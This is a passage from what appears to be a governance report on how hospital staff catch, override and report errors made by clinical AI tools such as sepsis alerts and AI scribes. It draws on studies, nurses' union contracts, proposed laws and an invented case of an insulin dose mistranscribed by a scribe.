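The last obstacle is effort. Accepting a draft may take one click, whereas overriding it means writing something else and perhaps explaining why. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. For a doctor with 20 consultations a day, that is an hour and a half of editing. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, and concluded that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one from scratch. This gives a tired doctor a reason to send the draft unchanged.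 A junior doctor who would have to wake a consultant to confirm a doubt has a similar reason.

### Whether explanations, experience or training help

Many hospitals hope that staff will catch more errors if a tool shows its reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

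| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from an accuracy of 73.0% with no AI, so this study, unlike the trial in Pakistan, shows that bad advice can be worse than none. Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and that difference could easily be chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the images clearly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have known how to interpret those images.

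Later results are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding an image that explained the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this second increase was not statistically significant. Written explanations may do harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

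More experienced staff are less likely to accept a wrong output, at least when reading scans. When the tool's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced mammography readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong in over half of cases. Festor and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between senior and junior doctors. A hospital that has only consultants review a tool's output will therefore still miss errors.

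The evidence on training is weaker. The doctors in Pakistan made more mistakes with faulty advice despite their 20 hours of instruction, so training of that kind does not remove the problem. The training may have reduced the number of mistakes, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In 2023, Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society, that showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions could help. The traffic-light trial supports something close to the first idea. Its warning concerned the particular recommendation in front of the doctor, which is probably more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

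### When staff ignore correct outputs

A clinician who distrusts every output will catch the wrong ones but also miss out on helpful advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors were wrong and the model was right in 171 cases, and the doctors kept their wrong answer in 61 of them (36%). They gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one at a similar rate (35%).

Medical Economics calls this distrust algorithm aversion, a tendency to override software even after learning that it is more accurate. The article reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

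Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model for other reasons. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have dismissed good advice, but others may have received none because they asked the model poor questions.

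*AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Doctors using AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone. These comparisons use written cases that already contain the relevant facts, whereas on a ward somebody first has to examine the patient and collect those facts.

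Alert fatigue is a more familiar form of the same problem. Staff who receive many unhelpful alerts understandably and gradually stop paying attention to them. Epic's first sepsis model had a positive predictive value of 12% at the University of Michigan, so a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would have been right about seven times in eight, but the remaining patients would have had sepsis.

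When the invented sepsis tool works as expected, it flags 42 of the 70 patients with sepsis each month. Suppose nurses are so tired of its alerts that they ignore half of the true alerts and half of the false ones. Only 21 patients then benefit, and the share of sepsis cases that staff act on because of the tool falls from 60% to 30%. The tool's sensitivity and PPV are unchanged, so none of the committee's stopping conditions would reveal the problem. To detect it, the committee would also have to measure how often staff respond to alerts.

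A less sensitive tool may then help more patients. Suppose the hospital raises the alert threshold, so that the tool flags only 35 patients with sepsis and 35 without it. If the nurses now respond to 90% of the alerts, about 31 patients with sepsis benefit, ten more than before. The committee cannot know that the response rate will rise this much, but it can try the new threshold on one ward and count how many alerts the nurses respond to.

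### How far the experiments apply to wards

Experiments could make staff look either more or less careful than they are on a ward. A third of the cases in the intensive-care simulation and half of those in the Pakistani trials contained planted errors. If a tool is wrong only once in 20 outputs, staff have more reason to trust it and may check less carefully. The simulation also left out the interruptions and competing demands of a real intensive care unit, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

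A written case ends when the doctor gives an answer, but in a hospital a pharmacist may question the dose an hour later, or the next blood test may show that the diagnosis was wrong. A 14-point fall in a reasoning score therefore does not mean that 14 more patients in every hundred come to harm.

Most participants in the randomised trials were doctors, but nurses handle many ward alerts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models use fixed text instead of a consultation that unfolds over time. The experiments are also too short to show whether staff lose skills after years of relying on a tool.

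Some evidence from routine care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier trained to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it did little better than chance. The doctors' test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This makes widespread copying unlikely at those clinics. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show how doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment. An occasional copied mistake would also barely affect the overall comparison.

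Staff behaviour in real use is difficult to interpret. For example, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies to patients and edited nearly all of those they did use. They may have been careful, or the drafts may have been poor.

For these reasons, a committee should not use the 83% from the simulation as a forecast for its own wards. The experiments are more useful for identifying risky conditions, such as when staff cannot check a tool's output against anything else.

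### What an override rate can show

Many hospitals count overrides because the EHR can record them automatically. In another invented example, a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Staff reject 30 (60%) of the wrong outputs, and the other 20 reach care. Staff also reject 38 (4%) of the 950 correct outputs. The override rate is therefore 6.8%, but fewer than half of the 68 overrides were right.

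The table compares this with two other ways of responding to the same 1,000 outputs. In one, staff override 68 outputs at random. In the other, they stop wrong and correct outputs at the rates in the intensive-care simulation.

| | Invented case | Random overrides | Rates from the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total overrides | 68 | 68 | About 317 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 | About 3 | About 42 |
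| Wrong outputs that reach care | 20 | About 47 | About 8 |
| Correct outputs lost | 38 | About 65 | About 275 |

The first two columns have the same override rate, but more than twice as many errors reach patients in the second. In the third, staff override most often and the fewest errors reach patients, but staff also reject more than a quarter of the tool's correct outputs. A committee can't tell from a high override rate alone whether a tool is being used safely, and it may do harm if it simply encourages staff to override more. The aim is accurate challenge, which means rejecting wrong outputs while still using correct ones.

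The number of correct outputs worth losing to catch an error depends on what the tool does. Moving from the first column to the third catches about 12 more errors and loses about 237 more correct outputs, which is worthwhile only if an accepted error does at least 20 times as much harm, on average, as a lost correct output. That could be true of a tool that sets drug doses. If its suggestion is rejected, the doctor chooses a dose as before, but an accepted error can kill the patient. It is unlikely to be true of a tool that suggests wording for a routine letter.

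Changes in the override rate are as ambiguous as changes in how much clinicians edit a scribe's drafts. To interpret it, clinicians have to review a random sample of the outputs that staff accepted, as well as those they overrode. In the invented case, only 20 of the 932 accepted outputs were wrong. A sample of 100 would include none of the 20 about one time in ten, so the committee would need a larger sample or several months of reviews.

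## Giving staff the right, the means and the protection to challenge a tool

A clinician who recognises a wrong output must also be able to reject it. National Nurses United, a US union representing more than 225,000 nurses, published a survey of 2,300 members in 2024. According to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*, 29% of respondents said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgement. The union campaigns for limits on AI, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is across American hospitals. A hospital can check for the problem more directly by asking a nurse on each ward to override a test output during a night shift.

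### Nurses' accounts and hospitals' replies

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She spends a week looking, without success, for someone who can override the AI scheduling system, which has put her on a shift she asked not to work. During the shift she looks for errors in AI-written chart summaries and AI-generated orders. Wells and Park, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that nurses often have to use untested tools without knowing who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. Because Susan is a composite, her story cannot show how often any of this happens, and the scheduling system is not a clinical tool.

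MeriTalk reports that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told a Senate hearing about nurses who cannot override clinical software without someone else's permission. In an article carried by ArcaMax, a nurse named Dennis describes pop-ups that appear when a nurse is late with a task such as giving a drug, sometimes while the nurse is still discussing it with a doctor. She says a nurse who lacks confidence might just follow the prompt. These pop-ups may be ordinary reminders rather than AI, but a nurse could respond to an AI alert in the same way.

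Hospitals have said little in reply. Dignity Health did not directly answer questions about the alerts Dennis described. Kaiser Permanente said its technology helps nurses work more effectively and improves patient outcomes. Mission Hospital in North Carolina, where nurses negotiated limits on AI, did not respond to Healthcare Brew, and the American Hospital Association declined to comment.

These exchanges leave it unclear how often software blocks nurses and how often nurses only feel unable to ignore it. The two problems need different remedies, because an override button added by IT staff will not help a nurse who expects blame for pressing it. The hospital's inventory could record who is able to override each tool and how, which would at least show where the software itself prevents an override.

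### A written right to override

A useful policy specifies which staff and tools it covers, and whether staff need permission before overriding a tool. A pharmacist's check is worth the delay when a nurse wants to exceed a dose limit set by a tool, because a mistake could kill the patient. But a nurse should never need approval to call a doctor about a patient with a low sepsis score, since a mistaken call takes only a few minutes of the doctor's time.

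Staff have no right to challenge a tool in practice if the software does not let them do what the policy allows. They may then work round the tool, for example by entering a false reading to clear an alert. The log will show few overrides by nurses, or long gaps between a nurse's attempt and a supervisor's approval.

Union contracts provide some examples. Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian in New York went on strike on 12 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that about 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified new contracts on 11 February, and more than 4,000 at NewYork-Presbyterian followed later that month. The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) says that over 20,000 nurses at 12 hospitals secured contracts with safeguards against AI for the first time.

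The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet hostile to the union's leaders, describes the safeguards at NewYork-Presbyterian and quotes some of the wording. A nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use his or her clinical judgement. This lets the nurse reject a particular recommendation and gives the union something to cite if a manager objects, but, as described, it does not require the hospital to find out why the tool was wrong or to stop using it. If AI directly reduces the number of employees, the hospital and the union "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts", which guarantees only a discussion.

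Nurses and managers can also disagree about what such a contract covers. In July 2026, Montefiore laid off 12 nurses who had dealt with insurers about patients' care. A union representative called this a breach of the new contract, according to Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that the hospital denies replacing the nurses with software and describes the program in question as nonclinical.

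Some contracts give staff a say before a hospital introduces a tool. Kane, NYSNA's executive director, writes that nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital won the right to review AI technology before it is introduced. According to National Nurses United, the 2024 contract at Mission Hospital prevents the hospital from using AI without the union's approval. A contract from 1199SEIU, another health workers' union, is milder and recognises the importance of getting users' input first. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reports that the nurses' new contract at Munson Medical Center in Michigan defines AI, which could prevent some arguments about what the other clauses cover.

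Reviewing a tool before launch gives nurses more influence than a right to override it, because an override rejects only one output at a time. A union veto is harder to justify because unions also protect jobs, and a tool that helps patients may threaten some of them. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, examine another approach, a 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. Whatever the agreement, a hospital would do well to keep talks about jobs separate from clinical concerns, so that managers can't dismiss a report that a tool missed sepsis as a bargaining move.

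### Recording decisions without penalising overrides

Suppose a nurse sees 20 outputs in a shift and disagrees with five. If accepting takes one click and overriding means filling in a two-minute form, the nurse spends ten minutes on forms, while a colleague who accepts everything spends none. The hospital could instead ask for a 30-second explanation of every decision. This would also take each nurse ten minutes, but agreeing would no longer save time. Tired staff would probably paste in the same phrase each time.

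It is usually better to make accepting and overriding the tool's recommendation equally quick, with an optional list of reasons for overriding. The hospital can then require a written reason only when the decision could seriously harm the patient, whether the clinician accepts the recommendation or overrides it.

Unequal records also affect investigations after an injury. If the EHR keeps a signed explanation of each override but no reason for accepting an output, an investigator can easily identify a nurse who rejected a correct warning but may find no record that a nurse who followed a wrong one made a decision. Staff who know this have a reason to follow the tool even when they doubt it.

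The timing of overrides can show whether they require too much paperwork. If staff override the tool much less often in the busiest hours, but chart reviews find just as many wrong outputs then, staff are probably accepting outputs to save time. Another warning sign is that staff record the same reason for nearly every override.

### Training on the tool's known failures

Most training covers how to use a tool. The 1199SEIU contract, for instance, commits the employer to training staff to use AI "effectively, efficiently, and safely". To challenge a tool, staff also need to know when it tends to be wrong. For Epic's sepsis model, that includes the period before the first blood count is back.

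Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*, analysed 34 publications on what nurses need to know about AI. They cite research in which nursing students without systematic training could often operate AI tools but could not relate the output to the individual patient. In another study, some students used an AI system skilfully but had great difficulty explaining the basis of its recommendations. A short course that stops once staff can log in would miss both problems.

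Training can increase misplaced trust. Kuang, Fong and colleagues interviewed doctors at a public clinic in Singapore where an AI tool sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal (*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, 2026). One doctor said a briefing on the tool's high sensitivity had reassured her that a "normal" result was probably right. But sensitivity does not measure how often a "normal" result is wrong, which is what she needed to know. In an earlier test by the same group, the tool's sensitivity was 93.2%, yet about 9% of the X-rays it called normal were abnormal. A briefing that led with the 9% figure would have given her a better reason to look closely at the image.

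Legislators have begun to propose requiring this kind of information. *HB4804*, a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, would require that nurses' training cover a tool's known failure modes and that nurses have access to the main factors behind a recommendation. A California bill, AB 2575, would require a written notice to staff explaining how a tool works, its limits and its data, according to a May summary from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

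The hospital can check whether the training worked by showing staff a set of real outputs, some of them wrong, and seeing which errors they find. Attendance records do not measure this. The hospital should repeat the exercise when a vendor changes the model, because staff may otherwise keep looking for a fault that the vendor has fixed and miss a new one.

### Help during the shift

Tool owners tend to work office hours, but a sepsis alert runs all night. Every shift therefore needs a named contact who knows the tool, or can quickly reach someone who does, and can tell staff what to do in the meantime. An IT helpdesk isn't enough, because it can't judge whether a patient's score makes clinical sense. If nearly all concerns arrive on weekday mornings, staff on other shifts have probably given up calling. The hospital can test the arrangement with a few unannounced calls, which will also show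 whether the contact list is up to date.

Staff sometimes disagree at the bedside about a tool's output. Suppose a sepsis score is high, and the nurse thinks the patient is getting worse but the doctor considers the alert false. A contract that lets the nurse use clinical judgement does not let the nurse prescribe antibiotics, so the hospital needs an agreed way to settle the disagreement. The nurse describes the findings that cause concern, such as new confusion or falling blood pressure, instead of just repeating the score. If they still disagree after 15 minutes, either can call a named senior doctor or the emergency response team without the other's consent. While they wait for a decision, they take the steps that are easiest to reverse, such as repeating the vital signs and sending blood for testing.

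The person who objects may be wrong, like the nurse in the London intensive-care simulation who talked two junior doctors out of a correct decision. The senior doctor should therefore assess the patient afresh instead of deciding which colleague to support.

Doctors and nurses on a busy ward will sometimes disagree, so if nobody uses the route for six months, staff probably do not trust it. The route may also be failing if the senior doctor nearly always sides with the other doctor. Reviewers can compare those decisions with what later happened to the patients.

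Any member of staff should also have the authority to request a pause when they suspect that the tool itself is faulty, and the on-call lead should have to answer within a fixed time, perhaps an hour. Letting every nurse switch off a tool for the whole hospital would go too far, because one mistaken suspicion could deprive patients on other wards of a useful warning.

This authority is of little use if the request waits for the committee's next meeting, or if managers expect the nurse to prove the fault first. A nurse who has seen three strange alerts on one ward cannot know whether there have been 30 on other wards. The hospital can measure how long staff wait for an answer and how often they ask again because nobody replied.

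### Feedback and leaders who act on it

Reviewers should tell anyone who raises a concern what they found, even if the tool was right. Otherwise, a nurse who wrongly overrode an alert may do the same next time, and one who was right may conclude that nobody reviewed the concern. At the Singapore clinic, a radiologist still read every X-ray, and a second doctor checked the reports that arrived the next day and could recall patients. If the second doctor handles a missed abnormality without telling the doctor who sent the patient home, that doctor may never learn that the tool was wrong.

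An automatic thank-you message is not feedback. If many people raise one concern each and never raise another, feedback may have failed. The hospital can ask a few of them whether they ever learned the outcome.

When a concern proves correct, leaders have to change something, such as the alert threshold, the ward where the tool runs or the contract with the vendor. They may be reluctant if they chose the tool themselves or announced it in public. Repeated concerns about the same fault are a sign that nobody has acted. If the complaints suddenly stop, leaders may have fixed the fault, or staff may have given up reporting it. Chart reviews can show whether the fault is still there.

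### Psychological safety

All of these measures depend on people being willing to speak. Amy Edmondson, whose work on teams is the usual starting point, describes psychological safety as a shared belief among a team's members that they can take risks in front of one another. In a hospital, staff who share this belief expect to be able to raise a doubt or admit an error without being punished or humiliated. Questioning an AI tool is such a risk because a nurse may turn out to be wrong in front of colleagues, some of whom may have helped choose the tool.

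Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*. They surveyed nurses at nine hospitals in Shanghai between June and August 2025. All nine used the same tool, which used a patient's vital signs and main complaint to recommend one of four levels of urgency. The nurses made the final decision and could override the tool. The researchers invited all 196 eligible nurses, who had each used the tool for at least three months, and analysed 162 valid responses.

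Nurses who felt safer using, questioning or reporting concerns about the tool also viewed it more favourably. The standardised coefficient was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.51), so a nurse who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on attitude, after adjusting for how well the tool fitted the work and how clear its explanations were. Attitude was strongly associated with intention to keep using the tool (coefficient 0.63).

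The survey measured nurses' intention to use the tool, not whether they caught its errors or whether patients did better. A nurse who likes a tool may even check it less carefully. All the answers came from one questionnaire at one point in time, so nurses who already liked the tool may have described everything around it more favourably. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the results as associations, not proof of cause.

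Jiang and colleagues also measured each nurse's own perception of psychological safety, whereas Edmondson defined it as a belief that a team shares. Essentially none of the variation in psychological safety was between hospitals, so the survey provides little evidence about whether some hospitals had created a safer climate than others. Individual shifts may have differed, but the researchers did not compare them.

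A hospital that wants to know whether staff challenge a tool should ask about particular events. In an anonymous survey, it could ask staff whether they had doubted an output in the past month and kept quiet, and what stopped them. If most blame the paperwork, a new form will help more than a campaign about speaking up, but it will make little difference if they blame a particular manager.

### Whether endorsement discourages doubt

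Kuang and colleagues' interviews with 20 of the clinic's 31 eligible doctors raise a difficulty for leaders who want staff to both use a tool and question it. Many of the doctors trusted the tool partly because the institution had introduced it. One said it seemed more credible with the whole institution behind it, and he assumed there were extra safeguards. Many also assumed someone had tested the tool rigorously. It had gone through local validation and regulatory approval, but doctors at another hospital might make the same assumption about a tool that had not.

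One doctor said that staff do what senior people tell them to do and "nobody [asks] 'why?'" He wanted staff to have a chance to comment before a tool arrived.

The evidence that endorsement suppressed doubt is mixed. The doctors readily criticised the tool for flagging too many X-rays as abnormal and for ignoring a patient's earlier images. Some preferred to wait for the radiologist before acting on an abnormal result. But they spoke in confidential interviews, which is easier than objecting to a manager. The interviewer was a doctor, and a colleague who oversaw the programme attended the first two sessions, so some participants may still have held back. The study also covered one clinic early in a pilot and did not compare endorsed tools with unendorsed ones.

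Radiologists reviewed every X-ray, which also made trusting the tool less dangerous. If a hospital endorses a tool without such a backup, staff may trust it just as much, but the hospital has fewer ways to catch errors.

Leaders can reduce this risk by saying exactly what they have endorsed, because "The committee has approved this tool" encourages staff to assume that somebody has checked everything. They could instead say that the committee tested the tool on adult emergency patients, that the tool missed about four in ten cases of sepsis, and that nobody has tested it on pregnant women. Staff then know where their own judgement matters most. The clinic's testing period offered a similar benefit, because doctors could compare the tool's results with radiologists' reports before relying on the tool.

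### How liability affects the decision

Fear of a lawsuit can push clinicians to follow a tool or to avoid relying on it. If a doctor overrides a correct warning, a patient's lawyer can use the record of that decision. But a doctor who follows wrong advice may have to explain why a trained professional accepted it, which is a reason to ignore the tool or wait for another opinion. In both cases, the doctor may choose what is easiest to defend instead of what the patient needs.

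The Singapore doctors mainly described the second fear. One worried about the legal consequences of treating a patient based on her own reading and the AI output. Another thought it unfair that all the responsibility would fall on the family doctor if radiologists stopped reporting the X-rays. Kuang and colleagues think such worries were lower than in many other studies because radiologists were involved.

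A third doctor believed that a widely used and recognised tool could help protect a doctor legally, but one still being trialled could not. If clinicians generally think this way, they will hesitate to rely on a new tool, but once it is established they may hesitate to override it, even though it still makes the same mistakes.

It is less clear how much these fears change behaviour. In the Shanghai survey, the link between liking the tool and intending to use it was weaker among nurses who saw more clinical and legal risk in it. The effect was small, and its confidence interval included zero.

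California is trying to settle part of the legal question. Existing state law prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so a clinician who followed a bad recommendation cannot use that argument to escape liability. AB 2575 addresses cases where a company or hospital blames the clinician. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, a defendant that developed, modified, selected or deployed a tool could not argue that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends the defendant's own liability.

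The bill would give makers and hospitals a stronger reason to find faults themselves instead of relying on a nurse to catch them. National Nurses United says it would stop makers and hospitals from scapegoating the health worker who used the tool. The nurse could still be held liable, because the bill bars one defence but does not remove the nurse's own duty of care.

Hospitals can reduce the pressure without waiting for new laws. A written policy can state when the hospital expects staff to follow a tool, when they should check further and who is responsible for the tool's faults. Staff should also note the clinical findings behind an important decision. "Patient alert, blood pressure normal, fever explained by flu" is a much better defence of an override than "alert disregarded", and it helps the next clinician.

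### Protection from retaliation

AB 2575 would prohibit employers from punishing workers solely for overriding a tool or relying on it, and would let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. Covering both choices is sensible, because a law that protected only overrides would encourage staff to reject good advice. The word "solely" may weaken the protection. An employer could say that it disciplined a nurse for slow work or poor documentation, when checking the tool had slowed the nurse down.

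The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), which Markey introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal, would go further. PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview* lists protection for whistleblowers, limits on sharing data that identify clinicians who override, and a committee that includes staff who are not managers. But Congress.wiki's summary warns that lawyers could still obtain override records in malpractice cases, so a nurse protected from her employer could still face those records in court. The bill remains a proposal, and Congress.wiki records no progress since its introduction in October 2025.

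Legal protection also comes late. A nurse who wins a complaint after a year has still spent that year in dispute with an employer. Many forms of retaliation are hard to prove, because a manager can assign worse shifts, refuse training or write a lukewarm reference without mentioning the tool. Agency staff are particularly exposed, since the hospital can stop booking them.

The hospital can protect staff who override a tool by keeping individual override rates out of performance reviews and pay decisions. The committee needs override data to judge the tool, but it rarely needs names. Someone outside the ward's management should check what happens to people in the year after they raise concerns, including their shifts, appraisals and departures. If they leave more often than their colleagues, the hospital should find out why, although a few departures could easily be chance.

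Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals try a "just culture" approach, in which staff can report problems and honest mistakes without individual blame, though they say researchers still need to test whether this works with AI. Under this approach, a hospital can still discipline someone who overrides every alert without looking at the patient. It should apply the same standard to someone who accepts every output without looking, or staff will learn that they are less likely to be disciplined if they agree with the tool.

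## Receiving and investigating reports of AI-related events

A nurse who wants to report a wrong AI output usually has to use the hospital's existing form for falls, drug errors and broken equipment. Somebody then has to recognise that an AI tool may have contributed, find out what it did, and check whether other patients were affected in the same way. Duke Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, has tried to build these steps into its ordinary incident reporting system.

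### How a report moves through Duke Health

Duke's incident form includes an AI flag, which staff mark if they think an algorithm played a part. Joyce and colleagues explain that the flag avoids a second reporting system and adds no burden for the people who report, mostly tool users and patient relations staff. It also keeps the whole event in one report, so if a sepsis alert failed on a night when the ward was short of nurses, one investigation can look at both problems.

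When a report is flagged as AI-related, a clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review. They look for the cause with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, who know the tool best but may be reluctant to find fault with it. Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI governance at Duke, says the reviewers still reach their own conclusion (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, 2026).

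The clinical reviewer records what happened, how severe it was, the cause and the remedy, even if nobody was harmed. The owners then carry out the remedy. Severe events go quickly to the leaders of AI governance. A hospital that adopts this process should judge severity by the harm an event could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. If a pharmacist intercepts a tenfold overdose, the same error could still reach another patient.

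Many concerns about AI tools are not safety events. For example, an alert may always arrive after the ward round, or an AI scribe's notes may be too long to read. Duke gives staff a separate inbox for these concerns and keeps them in a central repository. Someone still has to read them alongside the safety event reports, because ten complaints that a scribe garbles numbers are a sign that it could also garble a drug dose, even if none of the complaints involved a drug.

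Dashboards then show leaders the number of issues, safety events and severe events for each tool and location. They separate actual harm from near misses and from harm that staff reduced. Duke adjusts the counts for scale, though Joyce and colleagues do not specify how. Dividing by the number of outputs would be sensible. If staff filed 12 reports about a scribe that wrote 60,000 notes and four about an image tool that read 2,000 scans, the scribe would have three times as many reports. But the image tool would have ten times the rate, at 20 reports per 10,000 outputs against two.

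Duke manages more than 100 algorithms through its governance programme, but Economou said in March 2026 that Duke was still introducing the flag. She is also one of Joyce's co-authors. Neither account includes the number of events identified using the flag.

### Investigating a wrong dose in an AI-written note

In this invented example, a woman with diabetes arrives on a ward at 9 p.m. and tells the doctor she takes 15 units of long-acting insulin every night. The hospital's AI scribe writes "50 units" in the draft note. The doctor signs the note and orders 50 units. The nurse preparing the injection mentions the dose to the patient, who says it is far too high. The nurse withholds the injection and the doctor corrects the order. The patient comes to no harm, though 50 units could have caused dangerously low blood sugar. The nurse files a report and flags it as AI-related.

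The doctor signed a note without checking it, so an investigator could quickly close this case as a prescribing error. That finding would be accurate, but it would not explain where the 50 came from. Somebody may have said the wrong number, the software may have transcribed the right one incorrectly, or it may have transcribed it correctly and then made the error when drafting the note. The doctor may also have changed a correct draft. Each of these errors has a different remedy, so the investigator needs evidence to tell which one occurred.

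| What to preserve | In the insulin case | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The output staff saw | The unedited draft, the signed note and the edits between them | Whether the scribe or the doctor wrote "50" |
| The inputs | The audio recording and the transcript | Whether anyone said "50", and whether the software misheard |
| The software version | The scribe's version that evening and the language model underneath it | Whether an update came shortly before the error |
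| What the clinician knew | The doctor's account and the EHR's log of what was on screen | Whether the doctor had anything to compare the dose with |
| Other patients' records | Recent notes by the same scribe that contain an insulin dose | Whether the error has reached anyone else |

*From model failure to system harm* proposes that AI incident reports also include the tool's intended use, any uncertainty shown with the output, the group of patients affected, the corrective action and, where possible, how many times staff used the tool.

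The technical owner should save this evidence on the day of the report. A vendor may delete recordings after a short time, and a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes will soon differ from the one the nurse saw. Rerunning the tool later is a poor substitute because its output may vary and the vendor may have changed the software.

The investigator should ask the doctor what was on the screen and what else was available before discussing what the doctor ought to have done. In this case, the doctor had five patients waiting, and the pharmacy's list of the woman's usual drugs would not arrive until morning. A reminder to check every dose would have achieved little, because the doctor could only have checked the doses from memory.

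The patient clearly says "fifteen" on the recording, but the scribe software transcribed it as "fifty". The vendor had updated the software 12 days earlier.

The urgent next step is to look for other patients who may be affected. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* argues that AI errors in notes may be more uniform than clinicians' errors and harder to spot in routine review, so they can spread through the record unnoticed. The hospital finds 200 notes from the past month that contain an insulin dose, 120 from before the update and 80 from after it. At two minutes a note, staff can compare them all with the recordings in less than a working day.

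They find the same mistake in three more notes. Doctors had corrected two of these notes before signing. The third is still in the chart of a man who has gone home, so somebody has to phone him that day. Including the original case, there are four errors in the 80 notes since the update and none in the 120 before it. If the update had made no difference, the chance of all four falling after it would be about 2%.

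The hospital has good reason to suspect the update, and can test this by having the vendor run the saved recordings through the old and new versions several times each. If only the new version writes "50", the update is almost certainly the cause. Until the vendor fixes the problem, the governance committee has the scribe leave insulin doses blank for the doctor to fill in. If the hospital had closed the case as a prescribing error, the man would have remained at home with the wrong dose in his chart.

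The danger in this invented case is realistic. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who tried an AI scribe in a simulation named incorrect doses among its risks.

Many hospitals could not carry out this search because they cannot tell which notes AI helped to write. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), from the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), found this problem in veterans' hospitals. Staff could use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information, and often used them to draft notes or summarise care. The VA had no label for the resulting text and no AI-specific way to report problems with it. It required testing before launch and human oversight for its dedicated AI scribe, but not for the chat tools, which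 its leaders compared to search engines.

After an early warning from the inspector general in January 2026, the VA began working with the Defense Health Agency to let staff report AI-related events through their existing incident system. An investigator who receives a report about one note still needs a way to find others with the same problem. This can be difficult because a doctor can paste text from a chat tool into the record without leaving any sign of where it came from.

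### Why events go unreported

Fierce Healthcare's opinion piece *Our patients deserve better safety reporting. AI could be the answer* cites a federal inspector general's finding that American hospitals fail to capture about half of all harmful events. Fear of speaking up is one reason events are missed, and AI adds others.

Staff who report an event may not know that AI was involved. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health told a Duke event in March 2026 that MedStar's incident form lets staff indicate a possible AI problem, but he called this "a weak solution". He said frontline staff may notice that something went wrong and blame something completely different. Patients usually know even less, so those who complain about late treatment will seldom mention a model that failed to raise an alert.

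Staff also attribute AI errors to the user. The doctor in the invented case signed the note, so the incident form's "prescribing error" category fits. Ratwani described simulations in which doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts that contained an error, and 75% of the doctors missed it. If a hospital records each such case as one doctor's carelessness, it will never see that most doctors make the same mistake with the same tool.

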